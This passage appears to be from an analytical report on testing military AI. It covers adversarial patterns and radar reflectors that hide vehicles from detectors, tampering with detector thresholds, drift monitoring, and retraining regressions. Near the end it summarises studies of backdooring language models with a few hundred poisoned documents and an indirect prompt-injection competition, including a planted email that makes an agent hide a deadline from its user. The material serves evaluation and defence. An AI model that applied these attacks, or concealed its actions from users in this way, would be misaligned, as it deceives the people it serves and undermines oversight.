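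None of their three detectors had a category for Jeeps, two had not been trained on desert images, and one often labelled the Jeep a building. The researchers therefore looked mainly at whether a detector drew a box around the vehicle, regardless of the label. Without patterns, all three did so in most frames.

Du and colleagues' patterns worked at 40 and 60 metres, beyond the height of about 30 metres at which the RAND patterns failed. The limit depends on how many pixels the pattern covers, and so on its size, the camera and the lens as well as the height. Du and colleagues also had the advantage of designing each pattern for a known height, whereas the RAND drone kept changing its height and angle, as a real one would.

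Du and colleagues were mainly concerned with satellite surveillance, but their test from 60 metres provides little evidence of whether the attack would work there. In an image with 30 centimetres to the pixel, an A0 poster covers only about four pixels by three, which leaves almost no room for a pattern. Their conditions may be closer to satellite surveillance than to drone surveillance in one respect, because an enemy can predict a satellite's path better than a drone's.

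Zhang and colleagues concluded that an enemy might need patterns the size of football fields to fool distant aircraft. The arithmetic supports this if the camera is unchanged, since a pattern would have to be 250 times as wide to look the same from 25,000 feet as from 100. But a reconnaissance aircraft at that height carries a longer lens, which enlarges both the vehicle and the pattern on it. The conclusion holds only if the detector can recognise a vehicle from so few pixels that a pattern on its roof is no longer visible. Zhang and colleagues recommend such detectors for this reason, or several detectors that each work at a different scale.

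They also argued that patterns would not protect moving vehicles. Even if an attack worked in 99 per cent of frames, a detector processing 30 frames a second would spot the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, this calculation assumes that the attack succeeds or fails independently in each frame. But neighbouring frames look almost identical, so failures would probably come in bursts. If each burst lasted a second, the system would detect the vehicle for one second in every 100. At 50 kilometres an hour, the vehicle would travel about 1.4 kilometres between detections, which would make it much harder to track.

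### What weakens an attack outdoors

Printing or photographing a pattern changes it. Du and colleagues cite work by Kurakin and colleagues in which altered images lost some of their effect after being printed and photographed with a phone. Lu and colleagues confirmed this loss for other angles and distances. The camera also matters, because each camera model processes colour and sharpness differently. Woo and Lee cite a 2024 study by Wei and colleagues in which differences between cameras strongly affected how reliably an attack worked.

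The effect of light is less clear. On the side street, the printed roof pattern cut the white car's score by 80 per cent in shade and 72 per cent in sun, but the grey car's score fell by 75 per cent in both. In the car park, the blue car stood in shade and the other two in sun, so it is unclear whether its paint or the light made the attack so effective. Movement slightly weakened the attack on the grey car. The white car's score fell by 71 per cent as it moved through sun and shade, about as much as when it stood in sun but less than when it stood in shade.

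Bad weather weakens the attack, but it also degrades detection by itself, so an enemy may have less need of the attack. In Du and colleagues' side-street simulation, the attack lowered objectness by 71 per cent without weather effects and by about 62 per cent with them. In Woo and Lee's simulation, weather cut the detector's mean average precision from 56.2 to 34.2 with no pattern on the cars.

A pattern designed for one detector may also fail on another. According to Du and colleagues, earlier researchers found that patterns made for YOLOv2 had much less effect on its successor, YOLOv3, or on Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design. An enemy who does not know which detector the other side uses would have to guess or look for a pattern that fools several.

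Zhang and colleagues measured how much such knowledge helps an attacker in a digital experiment on a simple classifier, which sorted small pictures into ten categories such as cars and ships. The classifier was right 73 per cent of the time on unaltered pictures. When the attacker had a complete copy of the model, its accuracy fell to 8 per cent. When the attacker had to collect his own training pictures and guessed the model's design wrongly, accuracy still fell to 18 per cent. Blurring his training pictures to imitate a different sensor raised accuracy only to 20 per cent.

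This result fits poorly with one of the study's main findings, that attacks are hard to carry out because they require so much knowledge. Secrecy made a difference of only 10 percentage points in this case. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the pictures were so uniform that the attacker's model ended up similar to the defender's, and a military detector might behave differently. They still recommend keeping training data and model details secret, which makes sense if it takes little effort, but their results are not evidence that it would stop a capable enemy.

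Another defence was to keep spare models in reserve to replace any that the enemy had stolen. This meant dividing the training data among three models, which made each one weaker. When attacked by someone without inside knowledge, these models were right only 10 to 12 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for a single model trained on all the data.

The detectors in these outdoor tests are old by the field's standards, and Woo and Lee say their findings still need checking on other designs. They also mention newer research meant to overcome the weaknesses described here. Li and colleagues (2025) looked for background patterns that take up less space, and Liang and colleagues (2025) developed camouflage designed to withstand changes in angle and light. If such methods work from the air, they would weaken RAND's objections about size and viewing angle.

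### Radar, jamming and static

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from echoes that an aircraft or satellite collects along its path. It works at night and through vegetation, and printed patterns do not work against it. An enemy can instead use corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes with three faces at right angles that send radar waves back to their source. A reflector one foot wide can return an echo as strong as that of a 500-square-metre target and obscure nearby objects.

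Zhang and colleagues tested this idea by simulating the reflections. They first trained a detector on radar images of ten types of military vehicle set into larger scenes. Its mean average precision was 57 on the original scenes and fell to 32 with reflectors on the vehicles. This placement required no knowledge of the detector. Reflectors scattered at random had no measurable effect.

After Zhang and colleagues retrained the detector on scenes with reflectors, it scored 56, almost as high as before the attack. They concluded that reflectors would be a poor choice for an enemy, partly because an unexplained bright spot might lead a commander to send an aircraft with a camera. But they tested the retrained model on the same kind of reflector used in its training, and did not test larger ones, which they expect could hide a vehicle completely.

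The repair also depended on knowing about the attack. Zhang and colleagues compare this to radar and jamming in the Second World War, when the side that was first to notice and replace a defeated system gained an advantage. They estimate that installing a software update takes hours and retraining personnel takes weeks. The time needed to notice the attack is hard to predict because it depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts. An attack that hides vehicles is especially hard to notice because the screen simply shows fewer of them.

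Jamming and false signals may do more damage than reflectors. An enemy with suitable transmitters could insert noise or false objects anywhere in a radar image and deceive human analysts as well as software. Zhang and colleagues argue that such an enemy would have no reason to settle for signals that fool only the software. They did not test transmitters, which would have to track the radar very accurately.

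They did compare learned and ordinary methods directly for sound, where an enemy might want to stop software from identifying a speaker in an intercepted message. Their model identified speakers of Mandarin correctly 82 per cent of the time:

| Change to the recording | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Learned attack that people cannot hear | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
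| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Reducing the sampling rate, the number of measurements per second in the recording, did far more damage than the learned attack. Even a 10 per cent reduction, which listeners did not notice, had a marked effect. But the comparison was unfair to the learned attack, which targets software that transcribes speech, not software that identifies speakers. The attack succeeded every time against transcription software when the researchers fed the altered file in directly.

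The learned attack did not survive transmission by radio. Altered and unaltered recordings sent over a radio link both arrived with too much static for the software to transcribe, so ordinary interference disrupted transcription without any attack. The learned attack's main advantage was that it was harder to detect. A statistical comparison separated recordings with static, low volume or a low sampling rate from normal ones, but could not easily pick out those altered by the learned attack.

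Woo and Lee's random patterns are the closest comparison to visible camouflage. They achieved a large part of the reduction in detection without any knowledge of the detector, which suggests that covering a vehicle with almost anything helps hide it. A learned pattern reduced detection further, but a person can easily spot a brightly coloured sheet on a roof. That may not matter if people look only at images the software has flagged, since the pattern is meant to keep the image from reaching them.

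Zhang and colleagues left decoys out of their study. RAND's conclusion that attacks pose less risk than the academic literature implies therefore applies only to attempts to hide things. An enemy could use decoys to produce so many false alarms that analysts stop trusting the software or cannot check every alarm. Decoys also give the defender new examples for retraining.

### Using several sensors

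A sheet of paper on a vehicle's roof does not hide the vehicle from radar or stop anyone from intercepting its radio. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend combining cameras, radar and intercepted signals, so that an enemy has to fool all of them at once. A simple majority vote among the sensors can still give the wrong answer if two of them fail for the same reason.

An accident that involved no attacker illustrates the danger. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Two of the three sensor systems failed to recognise her correctly, so a majority vote would also have failed. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time it discarded the record of her movements, so it could not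 predict that she would cross the car's path.

Zhang and colleagues prefer a design that keeps following an object even when its label changes. In the military case, this would let the software match a radar echo to a vehicle that a camera saw a minute earlier, even if a pattern now hides the vehicle from the camera. They did not test such a system against an attack, so its benefit is only inferred from the accident and from the fact that each attack in their study affected only one kind of sensor.

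### DARPA's red teams

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has supported work on defences through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme. A more recent DARPA programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to find out how attacks work under realistic military conditions. It relies on red teams, groups that attack a system as an enemy would to find its weaknesses.

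DARPA's programme description, *SABER*, says that researchers usually test such attacks in conditions much more controlled than a battlefield, and that nobody has practically demonstrated them in operational settings. Zhang and colleagues would agree that laboratory and field conditions differ, but they judge the risk to be lower than the literature implies, while DARPA considers it largely unknown. DARPA's view is better supported for fixed targets, decoys and attacks through computer networks, which the RAND study either did not test or left out. For moving vehicles seen from changing heights, the Jeep experiment gives some reason to think the risk is lower.

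DARPA's SABER programme lasts 24 months and has four stages, according to *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). Red teams will repeatedly attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft in settings that resemble a battlefield, and improve their tools between exercises. The programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, says that no well-developed capability exists for checking AI systems already in use for vulnerability to such attacks. SABER concentrates on systems that could enter service within one to three years. DARPA hopes it will lead to a permanent way of testing instead of a single round of checks.

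The deadline for proposals was 6 May 2025, so a programme of this length could hardly finish before mid-2027. DARPA's descriptions set out the plan but give no success rates. Any results will be most useful if they include the time, access and knowledge each attack required, because a count of a red team's successes is not a failure rate.

Bastian is particularly interested in how an enemy might combine different methods, and the programme's rules reflect this. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) excludes language models but allows attacks that tamper with the software environment in which a model runs. A red team could therefore attack the computer that interprets a camera's images without changing what the camera sees.

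### Attacks through the surrounding software

A detector depends on many ordinary files and programs. One program prepares the sensor data, one file stores the trained model, another holds settings, and further software passes the results to a screen or a weapon. Smith, Martinez and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, warn in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (2023) that an intruder can subvert a model by changing configuration files or the data pipeline, without more sophisticated methods. They say testers should examine this.

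An intruder who can change a detector's threshold can hide objects without altering how they look. One of the cars that Du and colleagues photographed had an objectness score of 0.914 without a pattern and 0.288 with strips on the ground around it. The strips hid the car because its score fell below the detection threshold of 0.5. If an intruder instead raised the threshold to 0.95, the detector would miss the same car without any strips, along with every other object that scored below 0.95. Because the threshold applies to every vehicle the system processes, the intruder would not have to print a pattern for each one.

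A change like this is easier to discover than a pattern in the field if operators regularly run the detector on a few stored images with known answers and look for an unexpected drop in performance. The same check would not reveal a pattern on an enemy vehicle, since the stored images do not contain it. An intruder could also alter the data before it reaches the model or replace the model, perhaps with a version that fails only in rare cases that a small set of stored images might not include.

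*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) considers attacks on the software around a model often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model, but only if the attacker already has access to the computer system. This agrees with the National Academies' warning about conventional intrusions. Both are expert judgements, and neither source reports how often intruders succeed against military systems. The difficulty for the enemy is gaining access. A drone that is usually disconnected may be hard to reach over a network, though an intruder might still reach its software through a supplier or a maintenance computer.

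Zhang and colleagues excluded this route from their study because an enemy inside a military network could do much worse than fool a detector. He could shut the system down, for example. But an obvious failure would prompt an investigation, while a small change to the data might go unnoticed and let him keep his access. The small change may be more useful to an enemy who wants to move one convoy unseen.

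Smith and colleagues propose that a test team examine the model and its surroundings together. The team would first find out where data, settings and model files are stored and who can change them, then try to alter them and record how this affects the whole system's task. It would separately test the model on unfamiliar data and against evasion, poisoning and theft. Smith and colleagues recommend that the team be independent of the developers, partly so that its members don't have to fear for their careers if they find serious faults.

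This work overlaps with the security review for an authorization to operate, but a reviewer who looks only for ordinary software flaws might not check how a changed threshold would affect a target detector. Testers who look only at the model would also miss this. Strong network security would make such changes harder, but the National Academies point out that an enemy could still use camouflage and deception against the sensors.

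## Experiments with drift, monitoring and retraining

A change of landscape or season can reduce a model's accuracy as much as an attack does. Researchers measure the loss by training a model under one set of conditions and testing it under another. A good experiment also needs a control model trained on the new conditions, because the new images may be harder for any model. For example, a detector might find 95 per cent of vehicles on bare ground and 60 per cent on snow. If a second detector trained on snow also finds only 60 per cent there, the snow itself makes vehicles harder to detect, and retraining the first detector on winter footage will not fix the loss.

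### Satellite images from later years

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten drift tests, used such a control with satellite images. Models had to sort the images into 62 types of building and land use, such as shopping malls and road bridges. The training images dated from 2002 to 2013 and the test images from 2016 to 2018, according to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). In the world region where it did worst, the model labelled 32.3 per cent of the images correctly. A model also trained on images from the later years labelled 48.6 per cent correctly. Drift therefore lowered accuracy by about 16 percentage points, but the task was hard even without it. Models trained with three methods meant to make them less sensitive to such changes scored 30.0 to 31.7 per cent, slightly worse than with ordinary training.

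The differences between regions appeared only in the later images. A tester comparing regions on images from the familiar years would have seen little wrong, so testing each change separately can miss the damage that two changes cause together.

Those models are old, and developers now usually start from a large model already trained on millions of images, such as CLIP, which learned from pictures and captions on the web. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports results for the same satellite task. With ordinary fine-tuning (further training on the task itself), CLIP scored 40.2 per cent in the worst region, and the best method reached 42.8. That is about 10 points better than the WILDS model, but still below the 48.6 per cent that the older model reached with images from the right years. CLIP also scored 69.2 per cent on the familiar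 years, but that is an average over all regions, so the fall from 69.2 to 42.8 does not measure drift alone.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) compared 16 image models, some pretrained on satellite or aerial images and most of the others on ordinary photographs. They left each model unchanged and trained a small classifier on top of it, using clean images from four datasets. Then they added simulated cloud, blur and sensor noise at five levels of severity.

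| Condition | Average accuracy at grade 3 | Average accuracy at grade 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 66% | 47% |
| Cloud | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 15% | 8% |

Average accuracy on clean images was 84 per cent. The satellite models were no more accurate than the photograph models on clean images and no more stable on degraded ones. Training the whole model, or adding cloudy images to the training set, might have reduced the losses in accuracy.

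The order of the models also changed. Lehmann and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of models that keep their order minus the share that swap. For accuracy under grade 3 cloud, τ was 0.39, so about 70 per cent of pairs kept their order. Under grade 3 sensor noise it was 0.05, so only about half did. These figures are imprecise because there were only 16 models, but a buyer who picks the model that performs best on clean images may well not get the best one for bad weather.

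### Crops and the calendar

*Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of a change of place from that of a change of season. The researchers tested a released version of Prithvi-EO-2.0, a model for satellite images from NASA and IBM, that had been fine-tuned on about 5,000 American samples. They ran it without further training at 37 sites in 12 countries. Average accuracy was 65 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in Europe. The 25-point difference is only a rough measure of the accuracy lost through the change of place, because the American sites were also outside the training data and the researchers checked each region against a different reference map.

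The crop-classification model takes three images from different times of year. Kolluru and colleagues kept the location fixed and changed the image dates. Accuracy collapsed when the dates no longer matched the local growing season, and they concluded that much of the apparent loss of accuracy between continents came from image timing. Merging the 13 crop categories into 10 raised accuracy by 8.4 points on average without retraining. Part of such a gain is automatic, since fewer categories leave fewer ways to be wrong, but a military crew may not need finer categories, and "armoured vehicle" is often specific enough.

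### Radar images of vehicles

The closest public experiments to military target recognition use radar. Radar images change with the sensor, its resolution and the viewing angle, as *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) points out. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, collected airborne radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of terrain. They work at China's National University of Defense Technology. They tested ten recognition methods, changing one condition at a time:

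| Difference between training and test images | Accuracy of the best method |
|---|---|
| None (random split) | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Polarisation (orientation of the radar waves) | 84.6% |
| Steeper downward angle | 43.1% |
| Open ground in training, then city, factory and woodland | 33.6% |
| Other sides of the vehicle | 29.0% |

Random guessing would score 2.5 per cent. The scores in the first row are inflated because a random split can put nearly identical views of one vehicle in both the training set and the test set. Even so, changing the terrain or angle lowered scores far more than changing the band. This may not hold for other sensors. In *GeoCrossBench* (2025), which tests satellite models across wavelength bands, the best average score was 61.3 when the training and test bands matched and 22.8 when they did not overlap.

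The most accurate method on the random split, a radar foundation model called SARATR-X, scored only 19.5 per cent on new terrain. The method that scored best on new terrain had ranked fifth on the random split. Vehicle detection degraded about as much as classification, with the best detection score falling from 95.5 out of 100 on the random split to 37.2 on new terrain.

In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) used the same images to find out why. He trained one network on whole images, a second on images with a square around the vehicle blacked out, and a third on only the part inside that square.

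| Part of the image shown | Familiar terrain | New terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Square around the vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

A network could identify three in four vehicles without any view of them, apparently by recognising the surrounding ground. On new terrain the background was misleading, and removing it raised accuracy by 8 points.

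The background explains only a small part of the loss, though, since the network that received only the square still fell from 94.7 to 30.8 per cent. Liu and colleagues note that buildings and trees can block a vehicle's echo or add their own. Shaya's square also contained a good deal of ground, since it was 80 pixels wide and the outline of a typical vehicle measured 45 by 45, which left about two-thirds of the square outside the vehicle.

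In this study too, SARATR-X did poorly on new terrain, scoring 16.8 per cent, and it relied on the background more than a network pretrained on photographs did. Shaya worked alone and tried one training recipe for each network, but Liu and colleagues also found that performance collapsed on new terrain.

Large pretrained models have raised accuracy after drift in the WILDS satellite task, but drift still lowers their accuracy, and they have shown little benefit in the radar experiments.

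### From a benchmark to a war zone

These results show that software that scores well in conditions matching its training data can nearly fail in others, and they suggest which changes to test first. A programme that trained its radar software on open ground has good reason to test it in a town before relying on it there.

The size of the loss transfers less easily. Telling 40 similar civilian vehicles apart is harder than telling a tank from a bus, so a military detector might lose less. It might also lose more, because the benchmark vehicles stood in the open or near trees without nets, smoke or battle damage, and nobody moved them to defeat the detector. Benchmark selection also exaggerates the problem. *WILDS* excludes some datasets with real changes in conditions because performance on them did not drop much.

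Published scores are not always reproducible. Liu and colleagues report a score of 16.5 per cent on new terrain for ConvNeXt, a type of neural network, while Shaya got 22.8 per cent from a version of it on the same split of the images. Lehmann and colleagues cite an audit of 152 papers on satellite models, which found 46 cases where different papers' scores for the same model on the same test differed by more than ten points.

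Tamponi and colleagues argue that a system robust in one context may not be robust in another. An army would therefore learn more about its own detector by testing it on a few hundred labelled images from the front than by running another benchmark.

### Monitoring without the right answers

A monitor has to detect drift without access to the correct answers. Before deployment, the developer stores a reference set of test images and some measurements of each, such as its brightness and the model's confidence. In service, software takes the same measurements from each day's images and compares them with the reference. If they differ too much, it alerts someone, who sends a sample of the new images to analysts for labelling. Comparing their labels with the model's answers shows whether accuracy has fallen.

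One common comparison is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each level of brightness b, let F(b) be the share of reference images no brighter than b, and G(b) the same share of the new images. The test statistic is

D = the largest value of |F(b) − G(b)| for any b

With n reference images and m new ones, the usual limit for an alarm is about 1.36 × √[(n + m) / (n × m)]. Suppose that the detector from the desert has 100 reference images and receives 100 new ones after the first snow:

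| Brightness b, from 0 to 1 | Reference images no brighter | New images no brighter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 45 | 25 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 80 | 52 | 28 |
| 0.8 | 96 | 78 | 18 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The largest difference in the table is 28 images in 100, so D is at least 0.28. The limit is 1.36 × √(200/10,000), or about 0.19, so the monitor raises an alarm.

This limit allows a false alarm on one day in 20 when nothing has changed. A monitor that applies it to each of 20 independent measurements would raise at least one false alarm on 64 per cent of days. False alarms are even more frequent with consecutive video frames, because the frames are not independent.

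Large samples cause a different kind of needless alarm, in which the change is real but harmless. With 10,000 images in each set, the limit falls to 0.019. A clean lens that shifts D to 0.03 would then set off the monitor, even if the detector works as well as before. A crew that receives many such alerts will probably start to ignore them.

The same test can miss a change that makes the detector fail. Suppose tanks appear in 1 per cent of the images and the enemy covers every tank with a net. At most 1 per cent of the images have changed, so the nets can add no more than 0.01 to D. Even with 10,000 images, the monitor may raise no alarm while the detector misses every tank. Measuring only the objects that the detector finds would not help much, because the hidden tanks are not among them.

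Concept drift is even harder to detect. Suppose a detector labels 1,000 farm trucks "civilian" each month, and 10 of them carry shells in the first month and 300 in the second. If the trucks look the same, D stays at zero apart from chance variation and the model's confidence does not change, but its errors rise from 10 to 300.

### When confidence stays high

Monitoring a model's confidence may not avoid these problems. Confidence should fall in unfamiliar conditions, but in Kolluru and colleagues' experiment it often stayed high. When the image dates missed the growing season, the model mislabelled 12 to 51 per cent of each affected scene with high confidence.

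Lehmann and colleagues found the same overconfidence under cloud and noise. They also tested a common safeguard, setting aside the 10 per cent of images with the lowest confidence for a person to check. This improved accuracy on the remaining images when degradation was mild, but the benefit shrank to nothing as degradation worsened, because many wrong answers had high confidence. Most other tests would not reveal these high-confidence errors. For example, according to Lehmann and colleagues, *EarthShift*, a benchmark covering eight satellite foundation models and five kinds of shift, reports only accuracy.

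Rescaling the confidence scores on clean images had almost no effect under cloud. A more elaborate classifier roughly halved the gap between confidence and accuracy in heavy cloud, but tripled it on clean images. Kolluru and colleagues had more success with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the model several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. It registered the shift in all eight of their site comparisons. Eight is a small sample, however, and a small drone may lack the computing power for repeated runs.

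*Distribution Shifts at Scale* (Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues, 2025) describes another option, a detector that uses a model's internal activations to flag satellite images unlike its training data. In tests by Lehmann and colleagues, corruption changed the internal activations of satellite models less than those of photograph models, even though accuracy fell just as much. A monitor that reads those activations may therefore have a weaker signal to detect.

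### Who learns the right answer in war

All of these monitors depend on someone eventually checking the model's answers. A shop that predicts sales learns the true figure the next day, but an army may never learn whether a drone's detector was right. A strike can destroy the evidence, the wreck may lie behind enemy lines, and a vehicle that the detector missed leaves no record to check.

Suppose a detector flags 100 objects in a week. Troops later inspect 40 of them and confirm that 36 were military vehicles, so the detector was right about 90 per cent of the inspected objects. If nobody learns what the other 60 were, the share of all 100 that were military vehicles could be anywhere from 36 to 96 per cent. The 40 inspected objects are unlikely to be typical, since troops mostly reach objects on ground they hold.

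The misses are harder to count because analysts would have to search images that the detector did not flag. If one such image in 500 contains a missed vehicle, they would have to search about 15,000 images to find 30 misses. Analysts also work from the same picture as the model. They may spot a tank under snow, but they cannot tell from the picture whether a farm truck carries shells. That requires other evidence, such as an intercepted message or later footage of men unloading the truck.

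An army can produce some reliable labels by driving its own or captured vehicles past the sensor at known times. These labels work well for testing how the system handles changes in weather, season and camera, but are of little use for testing it on new enemy vehicles or the ways the enemy hides them.

The shortage of labelled data affects retraining as well as monitoring. Kolluru and colleagues cite work by Long and colleagues suggesting that crop models typically need about 3,000 labelled samples per category from a new region to regain their accuracy. If a military detector needed as many, an army would have to label 30,000 examples to retrain it on ten categories of enemy vehicle, possibly before the season changed again.

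### What retraining can break

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) warns that a system that keeps learning can develop regressions. The paper, from the Pentagon's digital and AI office and two research organisations, recommends monitoring, periodic retesting and careful version control, but gives no regression rates.

Civilian experiments give some idea of how much retraining can weaken a model's older skills. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* reports that fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, raised its accuracy on ImageNet from 68.3 to 81.3 per cent but lowered its average accuracy on four other image collections from 86.7 to 83.1 per cent. Engineers call this kind of loss forgetting.

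Average accuracy gives only a lower bound on the regression rate, which is the share of all images that the old model labelled correctly and the new one gets wrong. On one of the four collections, accuracy fell from 68.2 to 63.6 per cent, so the regression rate was at least 4.6 per cent. It was higher if the new model also corrected some old errors. Regressions can also occur when average accuracy improves, as it did on ImageNet. The new model still mislabels 18.7 per cent of the images there, and the two averages do not rule out that the old model labelled all of those correctly. Testers therefore have to run both versions on the same images and compare the results image by image.

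Developers can reduce forgetting by averaging the parameters of the old and new models. In the same experiments, this kept ImageNet accuracy at 81.7 per cent and brought accuracy on the other collections back up to 86.5 per cent. Restricting which internal features could change worked better, with 82.9 per cent on ImageNet and 87.8 per cent on the other collections, where it slightly outperformed the original CLIP. The experiments used ordinary photographs, so these methods might help less with radar or drone video.

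Shaya's radar study contains a more worrying case, because the update looks like a success when judged by average accuracy. A network trained only on images taken at a downward angle of 15 degrees identified 22.4 per cent of vehicles at 60 degrees. Shaya then trained networks that also had 60-degree images of 30 of the 40 vehicle types. Accuracy on those 30 types rose to 68.6 per cent. Accuracy on the other ten fell by more than half, to 9.0 per cent, although they had as many training images as before. Average accuracy over all 40 types would still rise from 22 to about 54 per cent.

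The networks labelled 89.5 per cent of the images of those ten types as one of the other 30 types. Shaya describes these as confident errors, but he counted the labels and did not measure confidence. In a war, the types without new images would probably be the enemy's newest vehicles, which the software would then report as familiar ones. Shaya suggests sending an image to an analyst whenever its angle is far from that of any training image of a candidate vehicle. This is easy because the radar operator knows the angle.

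Adding new conditions to the training data can also reduce performance on old ones. When Shaya kept the total number of training images fixed, networks trained at a single angle scored 83 to 89 per cent at that angle, while those trained at two or three angles averaged 71 to 85 per cent at the angles they had trained on. A developer who replaces half the desert footage with snow footage may see a similar loss in the desert, so it is safer to add the snow footage and keep all the desert footage.

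A model trained on an earlier version's output can inherit its errors. Suppose the detector finds 60 of 100 tanks on snow, and the developer, short of labels, uses its output as training data. The 40 missed tanks enter the training set as empty snow, and the new model learns to ignore tanks like them. If it is tested on labels made the same way, its score may even rise. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to limit the bias such feedback loops can cause, though the Act exempts purely military systems.

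The enemy can also contaminate the next version's training data, for example by parking decoys where drones will film them. If the developer records where each label came from, it can remove a suspect batch later. Testers can check the new version against a locked set of older, human-labelled images that were never used in retraining. This shows whether the detector still works in the desert, but the developer needs new, independently checked labels to find out whether it works in this winter's snow.

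## Experiments with language models and AI agents

A vehicle detector takes in an image and returns labels from a fixed list, so testers can collect images with known answers and count the errors. A language model accepts any text and can return any text. If a staff officer asks it to summarise forty reports, two good summaries may not share a sentence. An agent also acts through other software. It may search a database, open a document it finds and then change an entry in another system because of what the document said.

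*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) extracts 240 test practices from 26 mainly American, British and NATO documents and identifies eight assumptions behind them that agents weaken. One is that testers can sort situations into classes and try a single case from each. An agent might propose moving a maintenance unit between two support areas or, an hour before the main force goes into action, moving the unit that screens it. A test plan may class both as "unit reassignment" and try only the harmless one.

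Testers normally choose the inputs, but an agent selects which sources to consult, so two runs of the same test may rest on different evidence. Errors can also build up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and the steps are independent, it completes 50 steps without an error only about 61 per cent of the time. Real steps are not independent, because an agent may correct an early mistake or build on it, so testers have to run whole tasks.

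Some agents keep notes between sessions, so they change without a software update. Richard and colleagues describe an officer who takes over a watch and inherits both the agent's guesses and its observations, with no way to tell them apart. Because the version number has not changed since the agent was tested, nothing prompts a retest. Developers also replace the underlying model every few months.

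### Poisoned training documents

Language models first learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where attackers can also publish. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1 per cent, to poison a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute or Anthropic.

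Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained a short piece of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. The attack succeeded if the finished model produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the larger models were trained on far more clean text. It did not work with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens (word fragments), or 0.00016 per cent. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1 per cent of the tokens would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

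The planted behaviour was close to harmless. An enemy could use it to stop a model from summarising any document that contains the trigger, but the staff would see the gibberish and read the document themselves. An enemy would gain more from sabotage that is harder to notice, such as making an agent leave one unit's reports out of its summaries. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a few hundred documents could teach a model to do that, and they say more complex behaviour might require more data.

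They also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In a separate experiment, they trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behavior. The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters, and the commercial models on military networks are probably much larger.

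In another experiment, closer to real sabotage, they fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests.

In that experiment the researchers controlled the fine-tuning data, but an enemy would first have to gain access to it. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get such data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though researchers have studied this route less. An army that fine-tunes a model on its own reports therefore has to know where each report came from, because it cannot count on a large number of genuine reports to offset the effect of a few hundred planted ones.

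### Prompt injection against agents

Prompt injection, unlike poisoning, requires no access to the training data. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition that produced the largest public measurement of such attacks. The security company Gray Swan AI ran the competition with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models.

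In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. An attacker has planted an email meant to make the agent mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

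Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound for attacks of this type, because participants could read the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. Few real attackers would know that much. But the rates also include clumsy attempts by beginners, so a skilled attacker with the same access might do better than the average. They also warn against treating the rates as a measure of security in real use.

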